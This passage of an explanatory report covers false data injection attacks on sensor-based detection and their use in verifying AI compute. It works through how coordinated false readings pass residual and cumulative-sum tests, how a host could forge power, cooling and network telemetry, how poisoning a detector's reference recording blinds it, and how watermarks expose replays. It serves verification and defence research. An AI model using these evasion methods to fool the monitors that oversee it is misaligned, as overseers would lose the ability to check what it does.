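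Suppose someone lowers rack 1's reading to 40 kW and leaves the other two alone. No pair of rack loads fits readings of 100, 40 and 40 kW. The best fit is 46.7 kW for each rack, which would put 93.3 kW on the feed, leaving a gap of 6.7 kW at every meter. The total residual, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, is 11.5 kW. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 kW, unaltered readings would produce a residual above 2.6 kW only 1% of the time. An alarm set at that level would catch the change, but the operator would not know which reading was false because all three gaps are the same size.

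### Why a coordinated change passes

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) considered an attacker who adds a list of changes, a, to the true readings. They proved that the residual stays exactly the same if a = Hc, where c is any change to the state. They named this a false data injection attack.

The best-fit estimate is a fixed matrix K times the readings, and K undoes H, so KH is the identity matrix. The proof then takes two lines:

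new estimate = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
new residual = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = old residual

Here x̂ is the estimate from the true readings. The false readings change the estimate by c but leave the residual the same, so they pass the test if the true readings would have, whatever the alarm level.

To hide 20 kW on rack 1, the attacker chooses c = (−20, 0). Then Hc is (−20, −20, 0), and the meters show 80, 40 and 40 instead of 100, 60 and 40. The rack readings still add up to the feed reading. This also works with realistic noise. If the true readings are 100.4, 59.8 and 40.1, the feed reading exceeds the sum of the rack readings by 0.5 kW. The altered readings are 80.4, 39.8 and 40.1, and the difference is still 0.5 kW.

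Unlike Stuxnet's valve attack, this method doesn't require a recording of normal operation, and the false readings still follow real changes in the load. The attacker needs to know which meters respond to the load and by how much, but not the true load.

*Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that every test based only on this model should fail, including tests that use the residual in some other way. The altered readings are exactly what accurate meters would show if the state were x + c, so a test that has only the readings and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. A defender needs other information, such as limits on which states are plausible.

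Adding meters doesn't help if the attacker can alter their readings too. A second meter on rack 1, or a coolant reading, would add a row to H, and the attacker would have one more number to change.

### Tests on model power grids

Liu and colleagues tried the attack in simulation on five standard models of power grids, which have between 9 and 300 buses. A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version under the same title, give these results for the largest model, which has 1,122 meters:

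| Attacker's aim | Meters to alter |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error in the estimated state | 4 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, whatever happens to the others | 27 at most |
| A chosen error in one state variable, with all others unchanged | Fewer than 40, typically about 10 |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables, with all others unchanged | 55 to 140 |

Four meters were enough on all five models because most entries of H are zero. They are zero because a change at one bus affects only the meters around it. For example, if a bus is at the end of a single line, changing its state on paper affects four readings: the power entering at that bus, the power entering at its neighbor, and the flow at each end of the line between them.

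These numbers are for an attacker who can choose which meters to alter. The researchers also tested random selections of meters. With 30% of the meters, an undetected attack existed about 60% of the time on the 300-bus model but only 10% of the time on the 118-bus model. With 40%, one almost always existed on the 300-bus model. They also proved that an attack exists for any selection of more than m − n meters. In the rack example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough.

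An attacker who controls too few meters for a perfect forgery can still hide a false reading within the error that the alarm level tolerates. In the rack example, lowering only rack 1's reading by 2 kW would pass about nine times in ten. The 2011 version calls such attacks "generalized" and finds that they can introduce larger errors on larger grids. A small, constant false offset becomes easier to detect over time because it remains after random errors average out.

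All of these results come from simulations that use the DC model, a linear approximation of the grid. They show how few readings an attacker would have to change, but not how hard it is to reach those meters, many of which are in guarded substations. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that such attacks generally require close coordination across several meters, although the structure of H sometimes lets an attacker succeed with only a few. One controller that handles all the relevant readings would provide that coordination.

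### Protecting some of the meters

Now suppose the attacker can't alter the feed meter. The changes to the two rack readings must then add up to zero, so the attacker can no longer hide 20 kW. But the attacker can still make 20 kW of rack 1's load appear to belong to rack 2 by adding c = (−20, 20) to the rack readings. The meters then show 100, 40 and 60, the total is correct, and every equation holds.

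False readings can also obey the laws of physics on power grids. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an undetected attack that shifts the estimated load among customers in one part of the grid without changing the total.

How much this matters depends on what the meters are for. If a verifier wants to know how much power a site uses, one trustworthy feed meter is enough for everything on that cable. But if rack 2 is running declared work and rack 1 is not, the false readings make 20 kW of unexplained activity look like part of the declared work, and the feed meter can't reveal it.

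To rule out these attacks, the defender has to protect enough meters that any change to the state would alter at least one protected reading. That takes at least n meters, and they must be able to determine the state without the others. In the rack example, any two meters would do. For a feed that supplies 100 racks, each with its own meter, the defender would have to protect 100 of the 101 meters. Protecting the feed's meter secures the total, and securing the division among the racks takes 99 more.

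On the 300-bus grid, n is about 300, so a complete defense would mean protecting at least a quarter of the 1,122 meters. The other meters would still help find faults, but they would add no protection against coordinated false readings, because the protected meters already determine the grid's estimated state. Protecting fewer meters still makes an attack harder, and a defender could start with the meters that appear in the smallest attacks.

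### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs H, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the electrical properties of its lines. Liu and colleagues consider obtaining H a serious obstacle, because maintenance and equipment failures often change the connections and normally only the control center has the current details. They add that experienced operators might notice something odd even when the residual looks normal.

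An error in the attacker's version of H produces a residual, but the residual may be small. Suppose the cable to the two racks loses some power, so that the feed meter reads 1.03 times the racks' total. The true readings are 103 kW for the feed, 60 kW for rack 1 and 40 kW for rack 2. An attacker who doesn't know about the loss lowers the feed and rack 1 readings by 20 kW each, giving 83, 40 and 40. The feed should then read 82.4 kW, but the mismatch of 0.6 kW is too small to distinguish from meter errors of 1 kW. The mismatch grows with the amount of power hidden, so hiding a megawatt would produce a mismatch of 30 kW. Imperfect knowledge therefore limits how much an attacker can hide, and better meters lower the limit.

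This defense works against outsiders, but a host that built the site knows the wiring better than any verifier, and the verifier may have learned H from the host's own drawings.

Real grids are also nonlinear. In the more accurate AC model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where a set of nonlinear functions h replaces the matrix H. An attacker can still aim for h(x + c), the readings that belong to a different state, but the necessary changes now depend on the current state as well as the wiring, so the attacker has to know more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, an attack designed with the linear model may have limited effect on a large grid.

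False readings can still pass the residual test despite the nonlinearity. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the physically consistent sets of readings as a surface within the space of all possible readings. False readings that stay on this surface can be indistinguishable from normal ones. Xiao and Weng generated such readings from data and the general form of the power equations, and the readings passed residual tests on several AC models. These studies were also numerical and didn't use real meters.

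### Readings that change over time

The rack example covers readings at a single moment. In most processes, a defender can also check how readings change over time. Water in a tank rises at a rate set by the flow in and out, and a reactor takes hours to build up pressure. A model can predict the next reading from the current state and the commands sent to the equipment. The residual is then the difference between the predicted and reported values.

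*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor normally ran at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and became unsafe above 3,000. Three sensors measured the pressure, the rate of production and the composition of the gas leaving the reactor.

The researchers first attacked the sensors one at a time with no detector running. When they faked the lowest pressure reading the sensor could give, the controller closed a valve to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after nearly 20 hours. Attacks on the other two sensors never made the reactor unsafe. A plant that can afford to secure only one sensor should therefore choose the pressure sensor.

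The researchers then added a detector that kept a running total for each sensor:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |reported − predicted| − b)

At each step k, the total S grows if the gap between the reported and predicted values exceeds the allowance b, and shrinks if the gap is smaller. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ. A small error that persists will therefore trigger the alarm, even though a single bad reading may not.

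They assumed an attacker who knew the model, the commands, b and τ, and who kept every total just below its threshold. The attacker had three strategies. A surge attack did as much damage as possible at once and then held S at the threshold. A bias attack added the same small error at every step. A geometric attack began with a tiny error and multiplied it by a constant factor at each step.

The bias attack shows the attacker's difficulty most clearly. To stay hidden for n steps, the error at each step can be at most

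τ/n + b

For the pressure sensor, the researchers set b at 4.1 kPa and τ at 10,000. An attacker could then falsify each reading by up to 14.1 kPa and stay hidden for 1,000 steps, or by up to 5.1 kPa and stay hidden for 10,000. Both amounts are small compared with the 300 kPa difference between normal pressure and the danger level.

In the simulations, the detector missed all these stealthy attacks, yet the pressure stayed within safe limits, even when the attacker controlled all three sensors. Surge attacks failed because the reactor responds slowly. By the time it began to react, the attacker had used up the deviation the detector would tolerate. Geometric attacks came closest to causing harm.

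Cárdenas and colleagues caution that this reactor tolerates errors unusually well. Its designers built it to withstand many faults, and its behavior stays close to the linear model. A process with a smaller safety margin might fail under the same undetected errors. The attacker in these tests also controlled only the sensors, while genuine controllers kept operating the valves.

### How much can an undetected attacker do?

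Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, argue that this measure is useless against an attacker who knows the detector and adjusts to it. Such an attacker always stays below the threshold, so the share caught is zero whichever detector the plant uses. They propose comparing two other quantities:

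- how far an undetected attacker can push an important value, such as a water level, per unit of time
- how long the operators can expect to wait between false alarms

A lower threshold restricts the attacker more but interrupts the operators more often. For a given rate of false alarms, the better detector allows less harm.

The researchers tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant with real pumps, valves and water. One stage controlled the water's acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. They put a device between the controller and the sensors and pumps so that they could change readings and commands on the way. Their detector caught all of the ordinary attacks they launched first, so testing only those would have given a detection rate of 100%.

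The researchers then attacked the same stage with full knowledge of the detector, aiming to bring the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages filters and pipes. An attacker could do this undetected in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. Given enough time, the attack succeeded against every model, but the better model gave operators longer to notice it by other means.

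In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the water. The controller shut the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 meters, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 meters, so the attacker had to understate the level by 0.3 meters without being detected.

The kind of test made a large difference. A stateless test checks each reading separately. If it allows an error of 1 millimeter per second relative to the last reported level, the false level can fall 0.3 meters behind the true level in five minutes without any single step looking wrong. A stateful test, such as the running total that Cárdenas and colleagues used, adds up these small errors. In the experiments, undetected attacks lasted about 40 minutes on average. The stateless test prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent, while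 the stateful test did so with one false alarm expected about every 170 minutes.

Stateful tests also did better than stateless ones on data from a large American water utility and in simulations of a power grid. Yet most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed had used stateless tests.

At the water utility, the researchers found thousands of pairs of signals that rose and fell together. A model that used two related signals left the attacker less room to falsify readings undetected than a model of one signal alone. But this result assumes that the attacker has compromised only one of the two signals. If both pass through a shared control point, the attacker can alter the second to match the first, and the two-signal model loses much of its advantage.

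The simulations also covered attacks on the equipment itself. These are harder to hide than false readings, because the attacker has to predict how the process will respond. On a power grid, for example, the result depends partly on how much electricity customers use in the next few seconds. An attacker who can't predict this has to limit the attack or risk setting off an alarm.

An attacker who controls every sensor and every actuator (a device that acts on the process) faces no such limit. Urbina and colleagues point out that this attacker can report exactly what the model expects while driving the equipment into any state. The residual then contains only noise, so a lower threshold doesn't help. The Harvey prototype was built to do this through a single PLC. A host that controls all its own instruments and machines is in the same position.

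### Learned detectors

The equations in H determine which combinations of readings are possible, and past data can show which of those are likely. The readings 100, 40 and 60 satisfy every equation, but they look suspicious if rack 2 has never drawn more than 45 kW. *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015) reports that statistical learning methods can detect attacks of the form a = Hc better than detectors based on state estimation. Liu and colleagues cite Kosut and others, who looked for the same attacks using knowledge of which grid states are usual.

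A detector of this kind restricts the attacker's choice of c, because the false state has to look ordinary as well as physically possible. This helps if the attacker needs an extreme false reading, but it helps less if the attacker wants a busy machine to look idle, since idle machines are ordinary. A replay of genuine readings from a quiet day would obey the laws of physics and follow a familiar pattern, although the detector might flag it if the pattern didn't suit the time of day or the commands being sent.

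The models in the acidity experiment, including the nonlinear ones, were learned from the plant's data. They slowed the adaptive attacker but did not stop the attack. The same reasoning applies to any detector with a fixed threshold, because someone who has a copy can test false readings in private and use only those that pass. Keeping the detector secret helps, but an attacker with enough of the same data may be able to train a similar one to practice on.

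A verifier may also lack true readings on which to train a detector, whereas a plant owner can usually use data from before an attack. If the host has falsified its readings since the first day, a detector trained on them will treat the false pattern as normal and may raise an alarm when the readings become true.

### The noise of individual sensors

Every sensor has small random errors whose pattern differs slightly from one device to the next, so defenders can use the pattern as a fingerprint. An abstract in the online library of CPS-VO, a research community for computer-controlled physical systems, describes a method that extracts features of the noise in the residual and uses machine learning to identify which sensor produced it. In tests on two physical installations, one for water treatment and one for water distribution, the method identified many sensors with more than 90% accuracy.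 At the treatment plant, it also detected a class of "zero-alarm" attacks designed to get past statistical detectors.

An attacker who calculates a false reading from a model must also add noise, and a smooth or generic imitation may not match the real sensor's noise. Fingerprints are therefore a useful addition to a threshold test, which measures only the size of the residual. At 90% accuracy, a system that relied on each identification separately would still raise many false alarms, so a practical version would have to combine many identifications.

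The fingerprint is much less useful against a change of the form a = Hc. The attacker adds a fixed amount to each live reading, so the sensor's own noise stays in place. In the linear model, the residual does not change, so neither does any fingerprint taken from it. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli (2017) acknowledge in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* that an added offset can also preserve a physical watermark, a small secret variation in a system's inputs.

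Encryption can make offsets harder to add. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that if a sensor encrypts each reading so that only the defender can decrypt it, an attacker on the network can replace the reading but can't add 20 to it. The attacker then has to generate convincing noise for the replacement. Like a signature, encryption doesn't protect against tampering with the sensor itself.

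## Could power, temperature and network readings be faked together?

A host that supplies all the readings can make them agree, because it can alter every number before the verifier sees any of them. An intruder who has taken over only a few baseboard management controllers (BMCs) can't make all the readings agree, because other devices in the rack and building measure some of the same things. If the verifier owns the sensors, the host has to change what reaches them or hide its computing among activities that can't be distinguished even with accurate readings.

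These answers come from working out who controls each instrument. A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no public demonstration of faking power, temperature and network readings together on an AI cluster. In the closest experiments, researchers disguised the computing and left the readings accurate.

### An intruder who controls some BMCs

An intruder who controlled the BMC in one tray of a GB200-type rack could falsify every reading sent through that BMC, but not the power shelf's own reading, the switches' traffic counts or the coolant measurements.

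Whether the owner notices depends on how much power the false readings hide. If they hid 2 kW in one tray of a rack that draws 120 kW, the gap between the trays' readings and the shelf's reading would grow by 2 kW. In NVIDIA's example of a nearly idle rack, 14 kW already had no itemized explanation, so an operator would spot another 2 kW only by knowing how large the gap usually was. Taking over more BMCs to hide more power would widen the gap. If the intruder hid 2 kW in each of the 18 trays, it would grow by 36 kW, nearly a third of the rack's power.

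To remove every conflict between the readings, the intruder would also need to control the power shelves, the network switches and the building management system, or the software that collects readings from all of them. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that facilities mostly use the same few monitoring tools. Prometheus gathers the readings, a time-series database stores them, and Grafana graphs them. Anyone who controlled a data center's database could rewrite any past reading in it.

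The owner could bypass the database by querying the devices directly, but like the operators at Natanz, would first need a reason to look.

### A host that supplies its own telemetry

All the readings pass through the host's own systems before reaching the verifier, so one program at the end of that path could alter them all. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the most immediately available kind of monitoring uses records that computing providers already keep for commercial reasons, including power draw, network bandwidth and chip-hours. These records are also the easiest for the host to falsify.

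Rahman and Tajdari (2026) show in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a verifier could use such records, if they were genuine, to distinguish training, the process that creates or adjusts an AI model, from other work. Their program uses nine measurements that a GPU reports about itself once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It was right 98.2% of the time across nine GPU models.

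That figure assumes the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need to read the GPU in a way the host can't tamper with, sign the readings so that no one can substitute or replay them, and prove that the monitoring program is unaltered. Without the tamper-resistant reading, a host that controls the software could return forged values.

The laws of physics don't solve this problem by themselves. In a water-cooled rack running steadily, nearly all the electrical power leaves as heat in the water:

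power = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Water's heat capacity is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin (a rise of 1 kelvin, or K, is the same as a rise of 1 °C). A rack that draws 100 kW and warms its water by 10 K therefore needs a flow of

100 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.4 kilograms per second

If the host reports 60 kW at that flow, it must also report a temperature rise of 6 K. A host that supplies all three numbers can do this easily, because it can choose any two and calculate the third from one equation. The table shows how the host has fewer options as the verifier takes more of the measurements itself.

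| What the verifier measures | What the host could report to hide 40 kW | Do the numbers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 kW, 2.4 kg/s and 6 K, among other combinations | Yes |
| Flow only (2.4 kg/s) | 60 kW and 6 K | Yes |
| Temperature rise only (10 K) | 60 kW and 1.4 kg/s | Yes |
| Flow and temperature rise | 60 kW | No, 40 kW is unexplained |
| Power only (100 kW) | Nothing that works | No, the meter shows all 100 kW |

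A verifier who can't install a power meter therefore needs both cooling measurements. If the verifier has only one, the host can use it to work out which false value to report for the other.

Ordinary measurement error wouldn't conceal 40 kW. If, for illustration, the flow meter is accurate to 2% and each of two thermometers to 0.1 K, the combined error is about 2.5%, or 2.5 kW for this rack. But at a site with 1,000 such racks, a 2.5% error in the same direction at every rack would add up to 2.5 MW, enough to run 25 racks.

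Storing the heat wouldn't conceal it for long either. Ten tonnes of water absorbs about 116 kilowatt-hours as it warms by 10 K, and 40 kW of hidden heat would warm it that much in less than three hours. Heat can also leave in the air. In NVIDIA's sample readings, coolant flowing at 70.9 liters a minute warms by 4.8 K, which implies that it carries away about 24 kW if it is water. The rack's fans remove additional heat, so a verifier has to measure the air as well, or know how much heat it carries.

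Baker and colleagues suggest checking measured power against a site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. They also recommend inspecting the site for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, because even an accurate power meter would miss the electricity they supply.

Telemetry from the host has some value even when the verifier can't authenticate it. A detailed record commits the host to one account of what its machines did each hour, which an inspection, an employee or an outside measurement may later contradict.

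### A host facing verifier-owned sensors

If the verifier owns the sensors and the host can't alter their readings, the host could still use a bypass cable to hide some electricity from the power meter, but the heat would reach the cooling water. Hiding both would take a separate power supply and a separate cooling route, and hiding the traffic as well would take a separate network link. The host would in effect have to build a concealed section of the data center, which is much harder than editing three readings.

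Accurate sensors also leave some computing undetected, because chips can do very different amounts of work with the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues found that, on NVIDIA A100 chips, the most energy-intensive operation they tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the numeric format, meaning how the chip represents each number, and some came from the values being multiplied.

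They then compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work, on data that took a lot of energy to process. The other did the same operations on data that took less energy and used the difference for hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the machine's full capacity over the same period, and a power meter could not have revealed it.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that hidden work could reach 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in the declared format, and hidden work could use a faster one. The limit falls to 5.9% if the hidden work is of a particular kind and the verifier can also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. Nobody can yet observe the clock reliably in this setting. The energy figures came from the chips' own counters, which the researchers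 trusted for the experiment, and a meter on the supply cable would probably leave more uncertainty.

Measuring heat as well wouldn't reduce these limitations much. A thermometer can confirm that a power meter is accurate, but both measure energy, not what the chip calculated with it.

The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector fitted only to the declared work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

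The detector's weak point was the reference recording of declared work, which a verifier would have to make on the host's own machine. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised fewer alarms on honest work, so it would have seemed to be working well. The probe was accurate throughout. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must make sure no training happens during the recording, and should later test the detector with work that closely resembles what a cheat might hide.

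The results come from one small model on one GPU, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector. Still, the results show that a host that can't tamper with the sensors would have reason to interfere with the calibration instead.

### What network traffic adds

No equation relates network traffic to computing the way the heat balance relates temperature to power. A chip can work at full power for hours on data it already holds and send almost nothing. A host could also easily inflate its traffic by sending meaningless data.

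Network traffic helps show what kind of work a cluster is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Training a large model usually spreads the work over many chips, which must regularly exchange gradients, the proposed changes to the model. Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, can send out little more than text.

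In an example with invented numbers, the gradients for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. A group of chips that sends them out once a minute needs about 3.3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The same group generating 100,000 pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, needs 0.4 megabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times less.

Scher and Thiergart propose using the difference in bandwidth needs between training and inference to limit what a cluster can do. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else, which can carry the text that inference produces but not gradients. The verifier could enforce the limit through physical access, without seeing any code. The limit would not prevent the 128 chips from training a smaller model among themselves.

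Newer training methods may also weaken the evidence from low network traffic. If the group in the example exchanged gradients only once an hour, it would need 56 megabytes per second, which is about 140 times as much as inference needs, rather than 8,000 times. Scher and Thiergart consider advances in training across separate sites one of the main difficulties for verification. Low traffic is therefore good evidence that the chips aren't training a large model with frequent gradient exchanges, but weak evidence that they are idle.

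A network tap is a separate device that copies or samples data passing between machines, so it can capture the content of the data as well as the amount. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which taps record random samples of the data and of the instructions sent to the chips. The verifier re-runs some of these instructions to check that they do what the host says. No one yet knows how to prove from the samples that the cluster ran only the declared program.

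Tapping the network also has practical limits. Connections between AI chips carry terabytes per second, and tapping them would mean redesigning advanced hardware that is often proprietary. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and easier to tap, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside a server. At these speeds, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a small sample. Encryption would hide the content unless the host shared the keys.

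### Are Baker's six layers independent?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods meant to be enough to verify an agreement by itself. A complete layer would check that the declared work is what the host says it is, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers do nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centers.

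| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness its designers name |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Severe security problems, and suppliers the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and the verifier re-runs samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
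| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations through inconsistent answers | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | More adversarial, and harder for third parties to check |

They describe the layers as "largely independent". This is true of the basic measurements in the network-tap and analog-sensor layers. A tap samples data and a power meter measures current, so a fault in one wouldn't normally affect the other, and a host would need a different method to mislead each.

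The equipment and people around those measurements could be much less separate:

| Part of the system | Network taps | Analog sensors | Could one failure affect both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measurement | Data between machines | Power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions | Unlikely |
| Enclosure | Tamper-evident case | Tamper-evident case | Yes, if they use the same design or sit in the same case |
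| Supplier | Vetted manufacturer | Vetted manufacturer | Yes, if one company makes both |
| Inspection | Inspectors open a random sample of devices | Inspectors open a random sample of devices | Yes, if the same team is bribed, misled or kept out |
| Analysis | Computers that both sides have secured | Computers that both sides have secured | Yes, if both layers use the same computers |
| Search for hidden data centers | Tracking chips from the factory, or servers that refuse prohibited work | Whichever of these the other layer doesn't use | Less likely, if each layer uses a different method |

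The analysis computers are probably the most serious shared control point. Baker and colleagues suggest "trusted clusters", in which the verifier supplies and runs the machines while the host controls what information leaves the room. Both layers need such machines to re-run parts of the host's work. Sharing one cluster would be cheaper, but anyone who corrupted its software could make both layers' results look clean.

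The verifier may also have to buy the same model of AI chip as the host to repeat the host's calculations. A flaw planted by the manufacturer could then affect both the machines under inspection and the machines checking them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their remedies include converting the host's code to run on different hardware, because imitating the chip in software could take around 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert they interviewed.

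Network taps and re-running work also partly rely on each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps that see only the traffic between servers may work better as a supplement to re-running work than as an independent guarantee. Re-running work is harder to fool if the results must match values that taps have recorded.

Even a small chance of a shared failure would matter, as it did for the three channels that passed through one controller. Using different suppliers, inspection teams and analysis machines would lower that chance but cost more.

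Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that hosts could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research has made substantial progress. They also write that many of the methods face common security problems "which may be amenable to shared solutions". Sharing solutions would save money and effort, but several layers would then depend on each one.

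### Keeping a false record going for months

Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a host would have to keep its false readings consistent for all that time. If each day carried a 1% chance of a mistake that the verifier noticed, the chance of at least one would be about 60% over 90 days and about 84% over 180 days. This assumes that each day's risk is independent. A well-tested program might make no mistakes, or make the same one every day from the start, so a project's length helps the verifier most when conditions keep changing.

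Scale also makes the readings harder to fake. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* says that 100,000 GPUs produce terabytes of readings a day. Nobody could forge that by hand, so the host would need software that imitated thousands of machines, each with its own small sensor errors. Starting from real readings and changing them by consistent amounts, as in false data injection, would preserve many of those details. The volume makes checking harder too, because the verifier can examine only a fraction of the data closely.

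Different instruments should also record the same event differently. *Bit2Watt* (2026) studies an attack that uses GPU workloads to disturb the power supply. In its tests, the attack's pattern was clear in the GPU's own readings but became progressively smoother in measurements of the server and the rack. A host that invented a burst of activity would need to give it the right shape at each level, because a careful verifier could notice the same curve copied into every record.

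Repairs create events that the host can't fully plan. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, technicians would replace about ten GPUs a week in a cluster of 10,000. Each replacement takes a tray offline for a while, which changes its power, heat and traffic together. The new chip has a different serial number and slightly different sensor errors. The false record has to show each repair at the same time as the maintenance log, the stock of spare parts and any cameras in the room. A host could forge those records too, but more people would have to take part.

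According to Baker and colleagues, the people likely to know about undeclared work in a known data center include the researchers doing it, the officials who ordered it, the specialists who defeated the monitoring and the staff who run the cluster. If 50 people knew and each had a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. With ten people, it is 18%. Defeating the monitoring hardware would also take rare skills. Baker and colleagues interviewed an academic who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

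A determined state could restrict the secret to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues accept that this might work. The number of people needed also depends on the method. Programming a host to edit its telemetry just before sending it might need only a few programmers, whereas hiding a power supply and cooling system would involve electricians, plumbers and outside contractors. AI systems that can do engineering may reduce the number of programmers further, but people will probably still build and maintain the data centers.

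## How can a secret signal expose replayed readings?

A recording of normal operation passes consistency checks because its readings really did occur together. To expose it, a defender has to make the current readings differ from past ones in a way that no attacker could have recorded. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed having the controller add small, secret, random changes to the commands it sends to the equipment. Live readings must show the effects of the latest changes, which are missing from a recording. Engineers call the added signal a physical watermark.

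The method appeared a year before anyone had identified Stuxnet, though later papers often present it as a response to the worm. In the abstract of a talk for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* at the University of California, Sinopoli compares the replay attack to intruders recording security video and playing it back. Researchers could then cite Stuxnet as a real industrial case.

### Why a recording passes the usual test

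The method needs a model of how the equipment changes from one moment to the next. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, use the standard linear form:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ
yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

At step k, x is the state of the equipment (such as its temperatures and pressures), u is the commands and y is the sensor readings. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B determines how the commands change it, and C determines how the sensors respond to it. The random terms w and v are disturbances to the state and sensor errors, respectively.

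A Kalman filter uses this model to keep a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the next readings from its estimate and the latest commands. When the readings arrive, it moves the estimate part of the way toward them, and further if the sensors are more accurate. The residual r is the difference between the readings and the prediction.

In normal operation the residuals average zero and have a known covariance P, a matrix that describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals over the last W steps, scaled by their normal size:

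g = Σ rᵢᵀP⁻¹rᵢ

With m sensors and W time steps, g averages mW when nothing is wrong, so three sensors over ten steps give an average of 30. The alarm level is well above that.

A replay might seem certain to produce large residuals, since the predictions concern the present and the readings come from the past. At first it may. But the filter corrects its estimate with every reading it receives, including the false ones, so it can end up following the recording instead of the equipment. The difference between its current estimate and the one it held at the time of the recording changes at each step by the factor

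𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

where L is the rule that turns estimates into commands and K sets how strongly the filter corrects itself. If 𝒜 is stable, the difference shrinks to nothing. With a single state variable and 𝒜 = 0.5, a difference of 8 kW falls to 0.25 kW in five steps. After that, the alarm sounds no more often than it would without an attack. If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference keeps growing and the test catches the replay. Yaghooti and colleagues conclude that in the stable case the chi-squared test is useless against replays.

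An attacker can also reduce the mismatch at the start of a replay by choosing a recording made under the same operating conditions as the present. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, considers such an attacker. Stuxnet's valve attack got a similar benefit by waiting for steady operation before recording.

### Adding the secret input

With a watermark, the command becomes

uₖ = uₖ* + Δuₖ

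where u* is the command the controller would have sent anyway and Δu is a new random value at each step, with mean zero and covariance Q. The filter knows Δu and allows for it in the prediction. Live readings contain the same effect, so it cancels out and the residuals are no larger than before. A recording contains the effects of old random values while the prediction contains those of the new ones, and both add to the residuals. For a stable 𝒜, the average of g during a replay settles at

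mW + 2W × trace(CᵀP⁻¹C𝒰), where 𝒰 = Σ 𝒜ⁱBQBᵀ(𝒜ⁱ)ᵀ

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it measures the watermark's effect relative to the normal residuals. The factor of 2 appears because the old and new values contribute equally. The replay shifts the average only if the trace is above zero, which requires the watermark to affect at least one sensor.

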